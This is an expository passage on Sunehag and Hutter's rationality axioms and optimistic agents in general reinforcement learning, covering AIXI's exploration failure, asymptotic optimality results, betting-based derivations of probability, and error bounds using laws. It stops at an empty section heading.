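# Sunehag and Hutter's axioms of rationality and optimistic agents in general reinforcement learning

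## AIXI and the problem of exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much total reward as it can. Most of the theory assumes that the environment is simple in some way, but general reinforcement learning drops nearly all such assumptions.

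Between 2011 and 2015, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, both at the Australian National University for most of that time, worked on two questions in general reinforcement learning: which rules a rational agent's choices should obey, and how well such an agent can be guaranteed to perform. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015), a purely theoretical article, gives their fullest answer. The agent they favour acts on the most favourable hypothesis it still holds. The motivation for this agent comes from AIXI, an earlier agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, and from a weakness in AIXI that came to light ten years later.

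### The setting

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives, for every history and action, the next observation and reward, either with certainty (a deterministic environment) or with probabilities (a stochastic one). The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is the expected sum of future rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor γ:

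V(π, ν, h) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the next reward, and the expectation is over what ν may produce when π chooses the actions. The discount factor γ is less than 1, which keeps the sum finite. It also sets how far ahead the agent looks, since rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away add little to the sum. The value of 1/(1−γ) is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100,000 steps for γ = 0.99999.

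The better-known theory concerns Markov decision processes, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. An agent in a small process of this kind meets the same situations repeatedly and can keep statistics on them. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) points out that a chatbot cannot do this, because a person in the middle of a conversation never returns to the same state. Theorists often also assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) observes that this assumption removes all real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. General reinforcement learning assumes neither the Markov property nor ergodicity. The next reward may depend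 on something the agent did a million steps ago, and a single wrong action may put the good rewards permanently out of reach.

### AIXI

If the agent knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of computation alone. AIXI deals with ignorance by averaging. Take a finite or countable hypothesis class, the set of environments the agent considers possible, and give each environment ν in it a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. The mixture

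ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

is itself an environment, because it assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward after every history. AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ, h) from the empty history onwards. It needs no separate rule for learning. As the history grows, environments that gave the actual observations a high probability gain weight within ξ, and those that excluded them drop to zero, exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

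In AIXI's best-known form, the class contains roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, and an environment gets less weight the longer its shortest program is. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the broad class to Epicurus, who would keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and the weighting to Ockham's preference for simplicity. No computer can run this agent, so it serves as an ideal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes it as a theoretical gold standard for single agents. Sunehag and Hutter use the name more broadly, for the same construction with any class and any positive weights.

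AIXI's definition gives it some good properties. It is Pareto optimal, for instance, which means that any policy that does better than AIXI in one environment of the class must do worse in another. AIXI also learns to predict correctly the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of those it leaves untried, as Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

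### A line with six states

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the consequence with a small example. An agent is at s1, the left end of a line of six states, and can step left or right. Stepping left at s1 or right at s6 leaves it where it is. The reward is 0 at s1 and −1 at each of s2 to s5. At s6, the reward is +1 in environment ν1 and −1 in environment ν2, the only two environments in the hypothesis class. The negative rewards fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but shifting and rescaling all rewards alike would not change any decision.

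Sunehag and Hutter give no figures, so this example uses γ = 0.9. In ν1, an agent that walks right receives −1 four times and then +1 forever, for a discounted return of (2γ⁴−1)/(1−γ), or about 3.12. In ν2, it receives a fifth −1 on reaching s6, learns that it is in ν2, receives four more while walking back, and then stays at s1. Its return is −(1−γ⁹)/(1−γ), or about −6.13. With equal weights on the two environments, the expected return from walking right is the average, (γ⁴+γ⁹/2−1)/(1−γ).

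| Plan at s1, with γ = 0.9 | Value in ν1 | Value in ν2 | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk right, return if s6 pays −1 | 3.12 | −6.13 | −1.50 |

The Bayesian agent therefore stays at s1 forever, because nothing that happens there gives it evidence about the reward at s6. Its weights remain at one half each, so the same calculation gives the same answer at every step. If ν1 is the true environment, the agent always falls 3.12 short of the best attainable value and never finds out. (The printed example swaps the labels at one point and places the missed opportunity in ν2.) The agent has made no error by its own standards. It would leave s1 only if its weight on ν1 were above about 0.66 or γ were above about 0.93. Even an agent certain of ν1 would leave only if γ were above 0.84.

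After each history, an optimistic agent instead finds the policy and hypothesis that together give the highest value, and follows that policy. Staying has value 0 under either hypothesis and walking has value 3.12 under ν1, so the agent walks. If ν1 is true, it has found the best state. If ν2 is true, it loses 6.13 on the trip, but the reward at s6 rules out ν1, and the agent goes home and rightly stays there.

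With even odds and γ = 0.9, the optimist's expected discounted return from the first step is 1.50 lower than the Bayesian agent's. However, the optimist is guaranteed to act optimally from some point on, whichever environment it is in, and the Bayesian agent is not. A different prior can also make the Bayesian agent explore. Sunehag and Hutter add a third environment in which s6 gives a very large reward. If that reward is 10 and the three environments have equal weights, the trip is worth about 19.7. The agent then explores because its mixture has become optimistic, which is the idea behind their later conditions for AIXI to converge.

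### Which kinds of optimality an agent can reach

An agent can't be expected to act optimally while it is still learning which environment it is in, so the natural requirement is that it eventually do so. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two precise versions of this requirement. Both use the gap, at each time step, between the best value attainable from the history so far and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

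Both definitions compare the agent's performance with the best achievable from its current situation. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal, because no policy does better there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable stochastic environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that AIXI, like every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, fails to achieve even weak asymptotic optimality in some computable environments. His key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, since Bayesian agents are usually thought to balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. The six-state line is a small example of the same mechanism, but the failure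 there can be blamed on a badly chosen class, whereas AIXI's universal class leaves almost nothing out.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. Suppose an environment gives a reward of ½ for the action "up" and 0 for "down". A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each one loses a fixed amount of value. Now build a second environment that matches the first until that point, and in which a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every "down" from then on. With γ = 0.9, a run of three is enough. The policy never makes the run, so it never encounters the difference and receives at most ½ per step, while always playing "down" would be worth 0.81 on the same scale.

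Weak optimality is slightly easier to achieve, but no computable policy can have it, because one can write a computable environment that predicts the policy's every action and rewards only the other one. Lattimore and Hutter's incomputable agent achieves it with geometric discounting (the γ of the value formula). The agent keeps a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history, except that at step k it starts, with probability 1/k, a burst of random actions about log k steps long. The bursts have to grow because some discoveries take many exploratory steps in a row. If an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, even weak optimality is impossible, because the agent would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it has already lived, which is not a vanishing fraction of its time.

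The first of these negative results covers only policies that choose their actions deterministically. A policy that randomises can let its chance of exploring shrink to zero and still explore infinitely often, so it will eventually make the long run of "down". In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used this to construct Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, provided its horizon stays bounded. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Exploring at random at a declining rate is not enough in general. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never discover an effect that appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because its probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to only 1.

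None of this was available in 2012, when *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) avoided the obstacle by restricting the class of environments. If the agent knows that the true environment lies in a given finite set, the environment that defeats it in the proof above is either in that set from the start or impossible. This assumption allows a stronger guarantee than Lattimore and Hutter's agent provides, because after some time the agent is optimal, or very nearly so, at every step, without scheduled bursts of exploration. A Bayesian agent can fail even in a finite set, as the example of the line with two environments shows. The restriction makes the result less general, and Cohen and colleagues, reviewing the known strategies in 2020, list optimism as a simpler strategy that works in a restricted set of environments.

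### Planning over a shorter horizon than the designer's

Sunehag and Hutter also had a practical reason to distrust pure maximisation of expected value, which is that a real program can plan only so far ahead. Their example is MC-AIXI-CTW, which *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) presented as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The program learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Its hypotheses are context trees, models that predict the next symbol from the most recent ones, and an efficient algorithm updates their weights. Planning takes the most computation, because at every step the program simulates many possible futures and picks the action that does best in them.

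A designer who cares about the score over a very long run would want a discount factor γ of something like 0.99999. At every time step, the agent would then have to run simulations of 100,000 steps each, which is infeasible. In practice the simulations stop at the end of the current game, although the designer may care about a thousand games. This does no harm if the agent knows the rules, since playing each game as well as possible is also the best way to play a thousand. But an agent that is still learning has no reason to try anything whose benefit comes only in later games, so it is likely to get stuck with a poor policy. Veness and colleagues addressed this by adding random exploratory moves, which Sunehag and Hutter class as a heuristic.

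In the line example, a designer with γ = 0.99 and equal weights on ν1 and ν2 values the trip at about +42 and wants the agent to go, but the agent plans with γ = 0.9 and stays at home. Optimism makes the agent go, and so substitutes for the part of the horizon that the agent lacks the compute to plan over. The substitute is rough because the designer would want the trip only if ν1 had a weight of at least about 0.09, while an optimistic agent goes however unlikely ν1 is, as long as ν1 remains in the class.

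### The papers

Sunehag and Hutter's *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2011, at the same conference as Lattimore and Hutter's results, and derived Bayesian agents from rules about which bets to accept. The paper on optimistic agents and finite classes followed in 2012, as did *Optimistic AIXI*, which gave the agent several priors at once and let it act on the most optimistic one. *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (2013) allowed the agent to add hypotheses over time, and in 2014 Sunehag and Hutter presented the idea at a cognitive science conference in *A Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition*.

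Their long 2015 article, submitted in December 2013, combines and extends all five. It relaxes the axioms so that optimistic agents also count as rational, and it introduces laws, which are partial hypotheses that predict some features of the next observation in some situations and predict nothing in others. A companion paper from the same year, *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, extends the laws to the stochastic case.

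## Axioms for a rational agent and for a rational optimist

AIXI's definition assumes that an agent has probabilities and maximises expected value. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) asked what could justify this assumption. Their answer builds on earlier attempts to derive probabilities from choices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti interpreted a person's probabilities as the odds at which that person would bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is, from consistent preferences. Leonard Savage derived both in 1954. In reinforcement learning the rewards already serve as utilities, so Sunehag and Hutter needed to derive only the probabilities.

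Rationality in this tradition means that an agent's decisions are consistent with one another. The axioms don't require its beliefs to be true or even sensible.

### Four rules for accepting bets

Suppose an agent is about to observe one of m possible outcomes. A bet is a vector x = (x₁, …, xₘ) that lists the reward for each outcome. On a coin toss, (+1, −1.5) pays 1 for heads and costs 1.5 for tails. The agent may find a bet acceptable, rejectable, or both, which means that it is indifferent. The vector −x is the same bet from the other side. Sunehag and Hutter call an agent strictly rational if it obeys four axioms:

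1. Completeness: the agent finds every bet acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. Symmetry: x is acceptable exactly when −x is rejectable.
3. Convexity of accepting: if x and y are acceptable, so is λx + μy for any positive numbers λ and μ.
4. Accepting sure profits: if a bet pays a positive amount for every outcome, the agent accepts it and may not reject it.

Convexity would be doubtful for bets in money, since a person may sensibly take a small gamble and refuse the same gamble at a thousand times the stakes. It is more reasonable for rewards, because the agent aims only to maximise their sum. Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems, because it requires the agent to have an opinion on every conceivable bet. Only such an agent needs numerical beliefs; as the 2011 paper points out, an agent with a single task can often manage with qualitative ones, such as the belief that one pizza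 company is more likely than another to deliver on time.

None of the axioms mentions probability. Yet they imply that there are probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, unique once they add up to 1, such that the set Z of acceptable bets satisfies

{x : Σ pᵢxᵢ > 0} ⊆ Z ⊆ {x : Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ 0}

In words, the agent accepts every bet with positive expected value and no bet with negative expected value, always by the same probabilities.

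The proof is geometric, with each bet a point in m-dimensional space. Convexity makes Z a convex cone, a region that contains all sums and positive multiples of its points. Symmetry makes the set of rejectable bets its mirror image −Z, and completeness means the two cones together fill the space. Their interiors cannot overlap. If a bet x lay inside both, −x would too, and adding bets near x to bets near −x would make every small enough bet acceptable. Scaling these up would make every bet acceptable, including sure losses, which symmetry and the sure-profit axiom exclude.

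By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates the convex regions of acceptable and rejectable bets. It passes through the origin because the zero bet is both acceptable and rejectable. Bets strictly on one side are acceptable, and those strictly on the other are not. The hyperplane consists of the points where Σ pᵢxᵢ = 0 for some fixed numbers pᵢ. None of these numbers can be negative. If p₁ were negative, a bet with a huge payoff for outcome 1 and tiny positive payoffs for the others would be on the rejected side, although it is a sure profit. Dividing the numbers by their sum turns them into probabilities.

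For a coin, the hyperplane is a line through the origin, so a single nonzero point of indifference determines it. An agent that is indifferent about (+1, −1.5) has P(heads) = 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. This probability determines whether the agent accepts or rejects any other bet on the coin, except those it is also indifferent about. The agent need not represent the number. Sunehag and Hutter call the probabilities implicit because the decision maker could be a person, a dog or a list of rules.

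### Conditioning and Bayes' rule

The same approach covers learning. In the 2011 paper's example, an agent can judge any bet on a pair of horse races. Suppose A or B wins the first race, C or D wins the second, and the agent's decisions imply probabilities of 0.3 for A and C, 0.1 for A and D, 0.2 for B and C, and 0.4 for B and D. After A wins the first race, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays y if C wins the second and z if D does. The agent can treat this as a bet on both races that pays nothing if B wins the first. Its expected value is 0.3y + 0.1z, which has the same sign as 0.75y + 0.25z. The agent therefore bets as if C's probability were now 0.75, the conditional probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1). Bayes' rule follows from writing the joint probability of A and C as both Pr(A)·Pr(C|A) and Pr(C)·Pr(A|C).

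The axioms constrain the agent's decisions before the first race but do not stop it from deciding differently afterwards, so consistency over time is added by definition rather than derived from them. In a companion paper, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) list time consistency as a principle separate from rationality and note that an agent without it could later change its mind about the beliefs it started with.

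### A whole policy as one bet

An agent that can accept and reject bets can also choose between them. It prefers x to y if it would accept x − y, so it picks the bet with the highest expected value. If its action can affect the outcome, the agent uses a separate set of probabilities for each action.

Over T steps there are finitely many possible histories, each with a fixed total of discounted rewards, and a policy determines how probable each history is. Choosing a policy at the start is therefore choosing a single bet, which reduces the long series of decisions to one. The strictly rational choice is a policy that maximises V(π, ξ), where the environment ξ represents the agent's beliefs, and this is the general form of AIXI.

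The 2011 paper also derives the weighted mixture directly, by treating the true environment as the unknown outcome. A policy π is a bet that yields V(π, ν) if ν is the true environment. On the line with six states, walking right is the bet (3.12, −6.13) and staying is (0, 0). Any weights on the environments satisfy the axioms, so the companion paper relies on further principles to derive the simplicity weighting of AIXI's best-known form. One of these is that the initial choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and the rewards at stake.

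AIXI's class is infinite, and for infinitely many outcomes the result depends on which bets the agent must judge. If payoffs must shrink to zero along the list of outcomes, the agent's beliefs are ordinary, countably additive probabilities, meaning that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. If the agent must judge all bounded bets, only finite additivity is guaranteed. An agent could then judge bets by their limiting average payoff along the list, giving every single outcome zero weight. Sunehag and Hutter exclude such agents by requiring an agent to make the same decision on a bet as on that bet cut off after sufficiently many outcomes.

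### Deriving rewards instead of beliefs

A later result complements this one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over histories and ask when maximising a sum of rewards can represent them. They take over von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
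- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives mixing both with the same third option.
- Continuity: some mixture of the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

These axioms give every complete history a utility, but the reward for a step could still depend on everything before it. A fifth axiom removes this dependence by requiring that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t). The utility is then u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for step t alone. The discount factor γ(t) also follows from the preferences and may differ from step to step.

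Bowling and colleagues observe that Sunehag and Hutter's axioms are properties of the agent, whereas their own are requirements on the agent's goals. This difference changes the consequences of completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that completeness excludes goals with incomparable values, such as happiness and justice. Sunehag and Hutter's agent avoids comparing such values only because whoever chose the rewards has already compared them.

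### Accepting both sides of a bet

The strict axioms suit an agent that can plan its entire life in advance. For an agent that has to decide step by step over a shorter horizon, Sunehag and Hutter drop the symmetry between accepting and rejecting. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic AIXI*, had already connected that change to the use of several priors at once. The 2015 article calls an agent weakly rational, or a rational optimist, if it obeys these axioms:

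1. Disjoint completeness: the agent either accepts or rejects every bet, and never both.
2. Optimism: if it rejects x, it does not reject −x.
3. Convexity of rejecting: if it rejects x and y, it rejects λx + μy for any positive λ and μ.
4. Rejecting sure losses: it rejects any bet that costs something for every outcome.

The agent is now allowed to accept both x and −x, but not to reject both. Accepting two bets no longer commits it to accepting their sum.

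As a result, a set P of probability vectors replaces the single vector. The agent accepts a bet if at least one p in P gives it a positive expected value, and rejects it if every p gives it a negative one. The proof again uses hyperplanes. The rejected bets form a convex cone, but without symmetry the cone need not fill half the space. Any closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to one vector p. A bet outside any of these half-spaces is outside the closed cone, so the agent accepts a bet if even one p favours it.

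For reinforcement learning, the set P becomes a finite set of environments, and the rule for bets becomes the optimist's choice of policy and environment. Because the agent chooses again at every step, it may choose a different environment each time.

### Caution as the opposite rule

Economists had used sets of priors before, usually to explain caution. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with two urns described by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these choices, since indifference between the colours in urn B would give each a probability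 of one half, as in urn A.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people consider a set of priors for urn B and value each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the share of black balls could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and dollars count as utility, a cautious person values a bet on either colour at $30 in urn B and $50 in urn A. An optimist would value either bet on urn B at $70 and so prefer urn B.

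Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derive the cautious rule from axioms. They require independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome, and add uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of $100 whatever is in urn B, so a cautious person likes the mixture, whereas an optimist would rather have either bet unmixed. Gilboa and Schmeidler also derive the utilities from their axioms, whereas Sunehag and Hutter take them from the rewards.

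Sunehag and Hutter remark that swapping accepting and rejecting in their weak axioms yields a rational pessimist, who accepts a bet only if every p in the set favours it. The mathematics therefore supports caution and optimism equally, and the reason to choose one has to come from the agent's situation. Someone who only predicts can be cautious because they see the outcomes anyway, but an agent that learns from the results of its own actions has to take risks to get any experience.

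Caution also appears in recent work on AIXI. The probabilities in its universal mixture can add up to less than 1, and researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about a 2025 paper that Hutter co-wrote, casts doubt on this interpretation and replaces the defective mixture with a set of probability distributions. This recovers the usual value function for discounted non-negative rewards and gives a wider class of value functions whose optimal agents maximise value in the worst case.

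### A sure loss in two parts

The strict axioms protect an agent from what philosophers call a Dutch book, a collection of bets that it finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. De Finetti used this threat to argue for the laws of probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, anyone whose betting odds violate those laws is open to such a collection. The weak axioms give up this protection. Take a coin for which P(heads) is either 0.3 or 0.7:

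| Bet (heads, tails) | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.7 | Single belief of 0.5 | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1.5) | −0.75 | +0.25 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| (−1.5, +1) | +0.25 | −0.75 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Sum: (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (+1.5, −1) | −0.25 | +0.75 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| (−1, +1.5) | +0.75 | −0.25 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
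| Sum: (+0.5, +0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The optimist accepts both the bet (+1, −1.5) and the bet (−1.5, +1), so it is certain to lose 0.5, although it would refuse the same loss as a single bet. The pessimist would accept a certain gain of 0.5 as a single bet but turns it down if it comes as two separate bets.

Sunehag and Hutter reply that a sequential agent doesn't accept several bets at a time, and that accepting bets is the only way to learn when only those who bet see the outcome. The point about timing is incomplete, because a bookmaker could offer both bets one after the other on the same toss. However, the optimist's full rule is to compare whole futures, including bets it has already made. Once it holds (+1, −1.5), it declines the other bet, because accepting would lead to −0.5 under both hypotheses, while declining has an expected value of +0.25 if P(heads)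 is 0.7.

If the two bets alternate over successive tosses, the optimist takes both, switching hypotheses each time, and loses an average of 0.5 per pair whatever the coin's bias. Learning limits this loss. Suppose P(heads) is 0.7, and the agent discards a hypothesis once the other fits the tosses a hundred times better. This happens when heads or tails leads by six, after about 15 tosses on average, by which time the agent has lost a little under 4 on average. The discarded hypothesis is almost always the false one. The agent then takes only (+1, −1.5), gains an average of 0.25 per bet, and recovers its losses after about 15 more of these bets. An agent that gives 0.3 and 0.7 equal weight and considers only the current bet refuses both. If it sees only the tosses it bets on, it will refuse a profitable bet forever. A strictly rational agent with a long enough horizon would also try the coin,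 which is why Sunehag and Hutter keep the strict axioms for agents that can plan that far.

The reply is convincing only where the agent must bet to get information. If it would see every toss anyway, the optimist pays for information it could have had for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being open to a sure loss need not lead to any actual loss, but that the danger is real for someone forced to bet against an opponent trying to maximise profit. General reinforcement learning allows environments that contain such an opponent.

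### How much the weak axioms rule out

The weak axioms exclude some behaviour. Swapping an option with a return in [0.7, 0.8] for one with a return in [0, 0.3] always loses at least 0.4, so the agent must refuse. Some learning algorithms would make the swap during phases of pure exploration, because they pick whatever is most uncertain, and Sunehag and Hutter call such agents irrational. A strictly rational agent with uniform beliefs over the intervals would also reject an option with a return in [0.2, 0.85], because its expected return is 0.525, against 0.75 for [0.7, 0.8]. An optimist may choose it because its best case is higher, at the risk of ending up to 0.6 worse off.

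The set P determines how much risk the agent may take, and the axioms do not limit P. If P contains all probability vectors, the agent accepts any bet with some chance of a gain, such as (+0.01, −1000), and still counts as weakly rational. In practice, the choice of hypotheses has to prevent this.

The axioms also don't force the agent to be optimistic when it chooses between several bets. Sunehag and Hutter justify the optimistic choice x by showing that it is at least as good as every alternative y, meaning that x − y is acceptable or on the boundary of the acceptable bets. But the same is true of the choice made by an agent that fixes any one p in P and maximises expected value under it, because the expected value of x − y under p is then at least zero. So on the line with six states, the Bayesian agent that never leaves s1 is as rational by the weak axioms as the optimist that walks to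 s6.

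## Optimistic agents in deterministic environments, and what their guarantees leave out

The axioms limit how an agent may choose once it has a set of hypotheses, but not which hypotheses it considers. Sunehag and Hutter therefore build every agent in their 2015 article from two parts. A hypothesis-generating function takes the history and returns a finite set of environments. A decision function, to which the axioms apply, takes that set and returns an action. The choice of hypothesis-generating function depends on what the designer can assume about the true environment, and a good one keeps the number of mistakes low.

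The simplest assumption is that the true environment is deterministic and belongs to a known finite set M. One wrong prediction then refutes a hypothesis for good, so the hypothesis-generating function starts with M and removes whatever the history contradicts. (Under noise a wrong prediction rarely settles anything, and the agent needs a threshold for exclusion.)

### The algorithm

The agent for this case, which Sunehag and Hutter first published in 2012, works as follows:

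1. Among all policies and all remaining environments, find the pair (π\*, ν\*) with the highest value from the current history.
2. Act according to π\*.
3. After each observation and reward, discard every environment that predicted something else.
4. If ν\* is still in the set, continue with π\*. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Suppose the agent can pull one of three levers at each step and has three hypotheses about the rewards:

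| Hypothesis | Lever A | Lever B | Lever C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 (true) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Hypothesis 1 predicts the highest reward, so the agent pulls lever B. It receives 0.3 and discards hypothesis 1. The other two hypotheses both predict 0.6 per step from lever A. If the agent settles on hypothesis 2, it acts optimally by pulling lever A forever, but it never finds out that the hypothesis is wrong about lever C.

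### Why the agent ends up optimal

This happens in every finite class. The true environment μ never makes a wrong prediction, so it never leaves the set. Each contradiction removes at least one of the others, so the contradictions must stop at some time T. From then on the agent follows one policy π\* for one hypothesis ν\*, and everything it observes agrees with ν\*. The rewards that π\* collects in the true environment are exactly those that ν\* predicts, which means that π\* has the same value in both. But the agent picked this pair because no remaining pair had a higher value, and the remaining pairs include the true environment with its own best policy. Hence, for every history h after T,

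V(π\*, μ, h) = V(π\*, ν\*, h) ≥ max over π of V(π, μ, h).

No policy can exceed the maximum, so π\* is optimal in μ. The inequality depends on optimism. The Bayesian agent at s1 on the six-state line also sees nothing that contradicts its expectations, but it does not pursue the highest value possible across the remaining hypotheses.

The argument assumes that the best pair at the moment of choice is still the best pair later. Suppose instead that, after k steps without a contradiction, another pair (π′, ν′) had a higher value. Both hypotheses predicted the rewards of those k steps correctly, so the discounted sum C of these rewards is the same under both. At the start, following π\* for k steps and then switching to π′ would have been worth C + γᵏV(π′, ν′) in ν′. This is more than C + γᵏV(π\*, ν\*), the value of the pair the agent chose, so the agent would not have chosen (π\*, ν\*).

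This works because geometric discounting keeps the relative weight of two future rewards the same as they come closer. An agent that instead divides a reward k steps away by 1 + k prefers a reward of 1 in eleven steps to 0.6 in ten, but changes its mind once it can have the 0.6 immediately. It can therefore abandon its plan even though nothing has contradicted its hypothesis.

Sunehag and Hutter call the algorithm above conservative because it keeps a hypothesis for as long as possible. A liberal version searches for the best pair again at every step and may switch back and forth between hypotheses that predict equally high returns. It also becomes optimal, but the proof is more delicate because the environments not yet ruled out agree only along the path the agent takes and may differ completely elsewhere.

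### Counting the errors

Eventual optimality leaves open how much goes wrong first. An ε-error is a time step at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best attainable from there. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the number of ε-errors is at most

(|M| − 1) · (−log ε(1−γ)) / (1−γ),

where |M| is the number of environments in the class and the logarithm is natural.

The proof uses a finite horizon of ℓ steps. Rewards more than ℓ steps away contribute at most γ^ℓ/(1−γ) in total, which equals ε when ℓ = log(ε(1−γ)) / log γ. If the current hypothesis is not contradicted in the next ℓ steps, the agent gets the predicted rewards for those steps, and anything that happens later can reduce its return by at most ε. An ε-error is therefore possible only during the ℓ steps before a contradiction. There are at most |M| − 1 contradictions, so ε-errors can occur in at most ℓ(|M| − 1) steps, and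 ℓ is slightly smaller than the fraction in the formula.

For γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, so ε = 0.1 is a tolerance of 1%. Each contradiction then accounts for at most 46 errors, and the limit for a class of 11 environments is about 460. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1% raises this limit only to about 690. A longer horizon raises it much more. With γ = 0.99999 and a tolerance of 1%, the limit for the same class is about 4.6 million.

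The formula limits the number of errors but not when they happen. A false hypothesis may agree with the truth for a million steps before it causes an error, so the agent generally can't know that it has made its last one.

The dependence on the number of environments is a bigger problem for practical use. In general, no agent can avoid it. For example, if one of N codes opens a safe and each failed attempt rules out only the code tried, any agent may fail N − 1 times. But many classes of environments have more structure. In a Markov decision process, one observed transition gives the agent information about every environment that contains the same state, and the known bounds grow with the number of states, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of environments.

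### Laws

Sunehag and Hutter introduce laws to get a similar saving without the Markov assumption. They treat an observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. For every history and action, a law gives each feature either a predicted value or no prediction.

A set of laws is complete if, for every history and action, at least one of its laws predicts each feature. It is coherent if its laws never make conflicting predictions for the same feature. A complete and coherent set determines exactly one environment. A collection of laws generates all the environments that its complete and coherent subsets determine.

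Coherence lets the agent discard a law after one wrong prediction, along with every environment that contains it. Without coherence, an environment could follow a law in some situations and override it in others, so a wrong prediction would rule out only that environment. The factor |M| − 1 in the bound becomes the number of laws minus the smallest number of laws needed to make up a complete environment. That number can be subtracted because the laws of the true environment never make a wrong prediction.

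In Sunehag and Hutter's example, an observation consists of a fixed number of binary features that never change. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 environments but only 40 laws, one for each possible value of each feature, and each environment needs 20 of them. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, counting laws instead of environments lowers the bound from about 48 million errors to about 921. The example illustrates the counting, but the problem is easy because a single observation reveals all 20 features. The agent also can't make an error, since its actions affect nothing.

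The agent has something to learn in a circuit of 20 rooms, each with two levers, where one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent pulls a lever and moves on to the next room. There are again 2²⁰ environments, all generated by two possible laws for each room and one law for the movement. The bound is again 921, but the optimistic agent makes at most 20 errors, because it pulls the wrong lever at most once in each room, always on the first round.

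Here the laws change only how many contradictions the proof has to allow for. The agent behaves the same with or without them, because an environment makes a wrong prediction exactly when one of its laws does. The agent also still has to search for the best policy and hypothesis. In the worst case, each law is a whole environment and the bound is no better than before. In their companion paper on stochastic laws, Sunehag and Hutter propose the number of laws needed to generate a class as a natural measure of its complexity.

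### Heaven, hell and self-destruction

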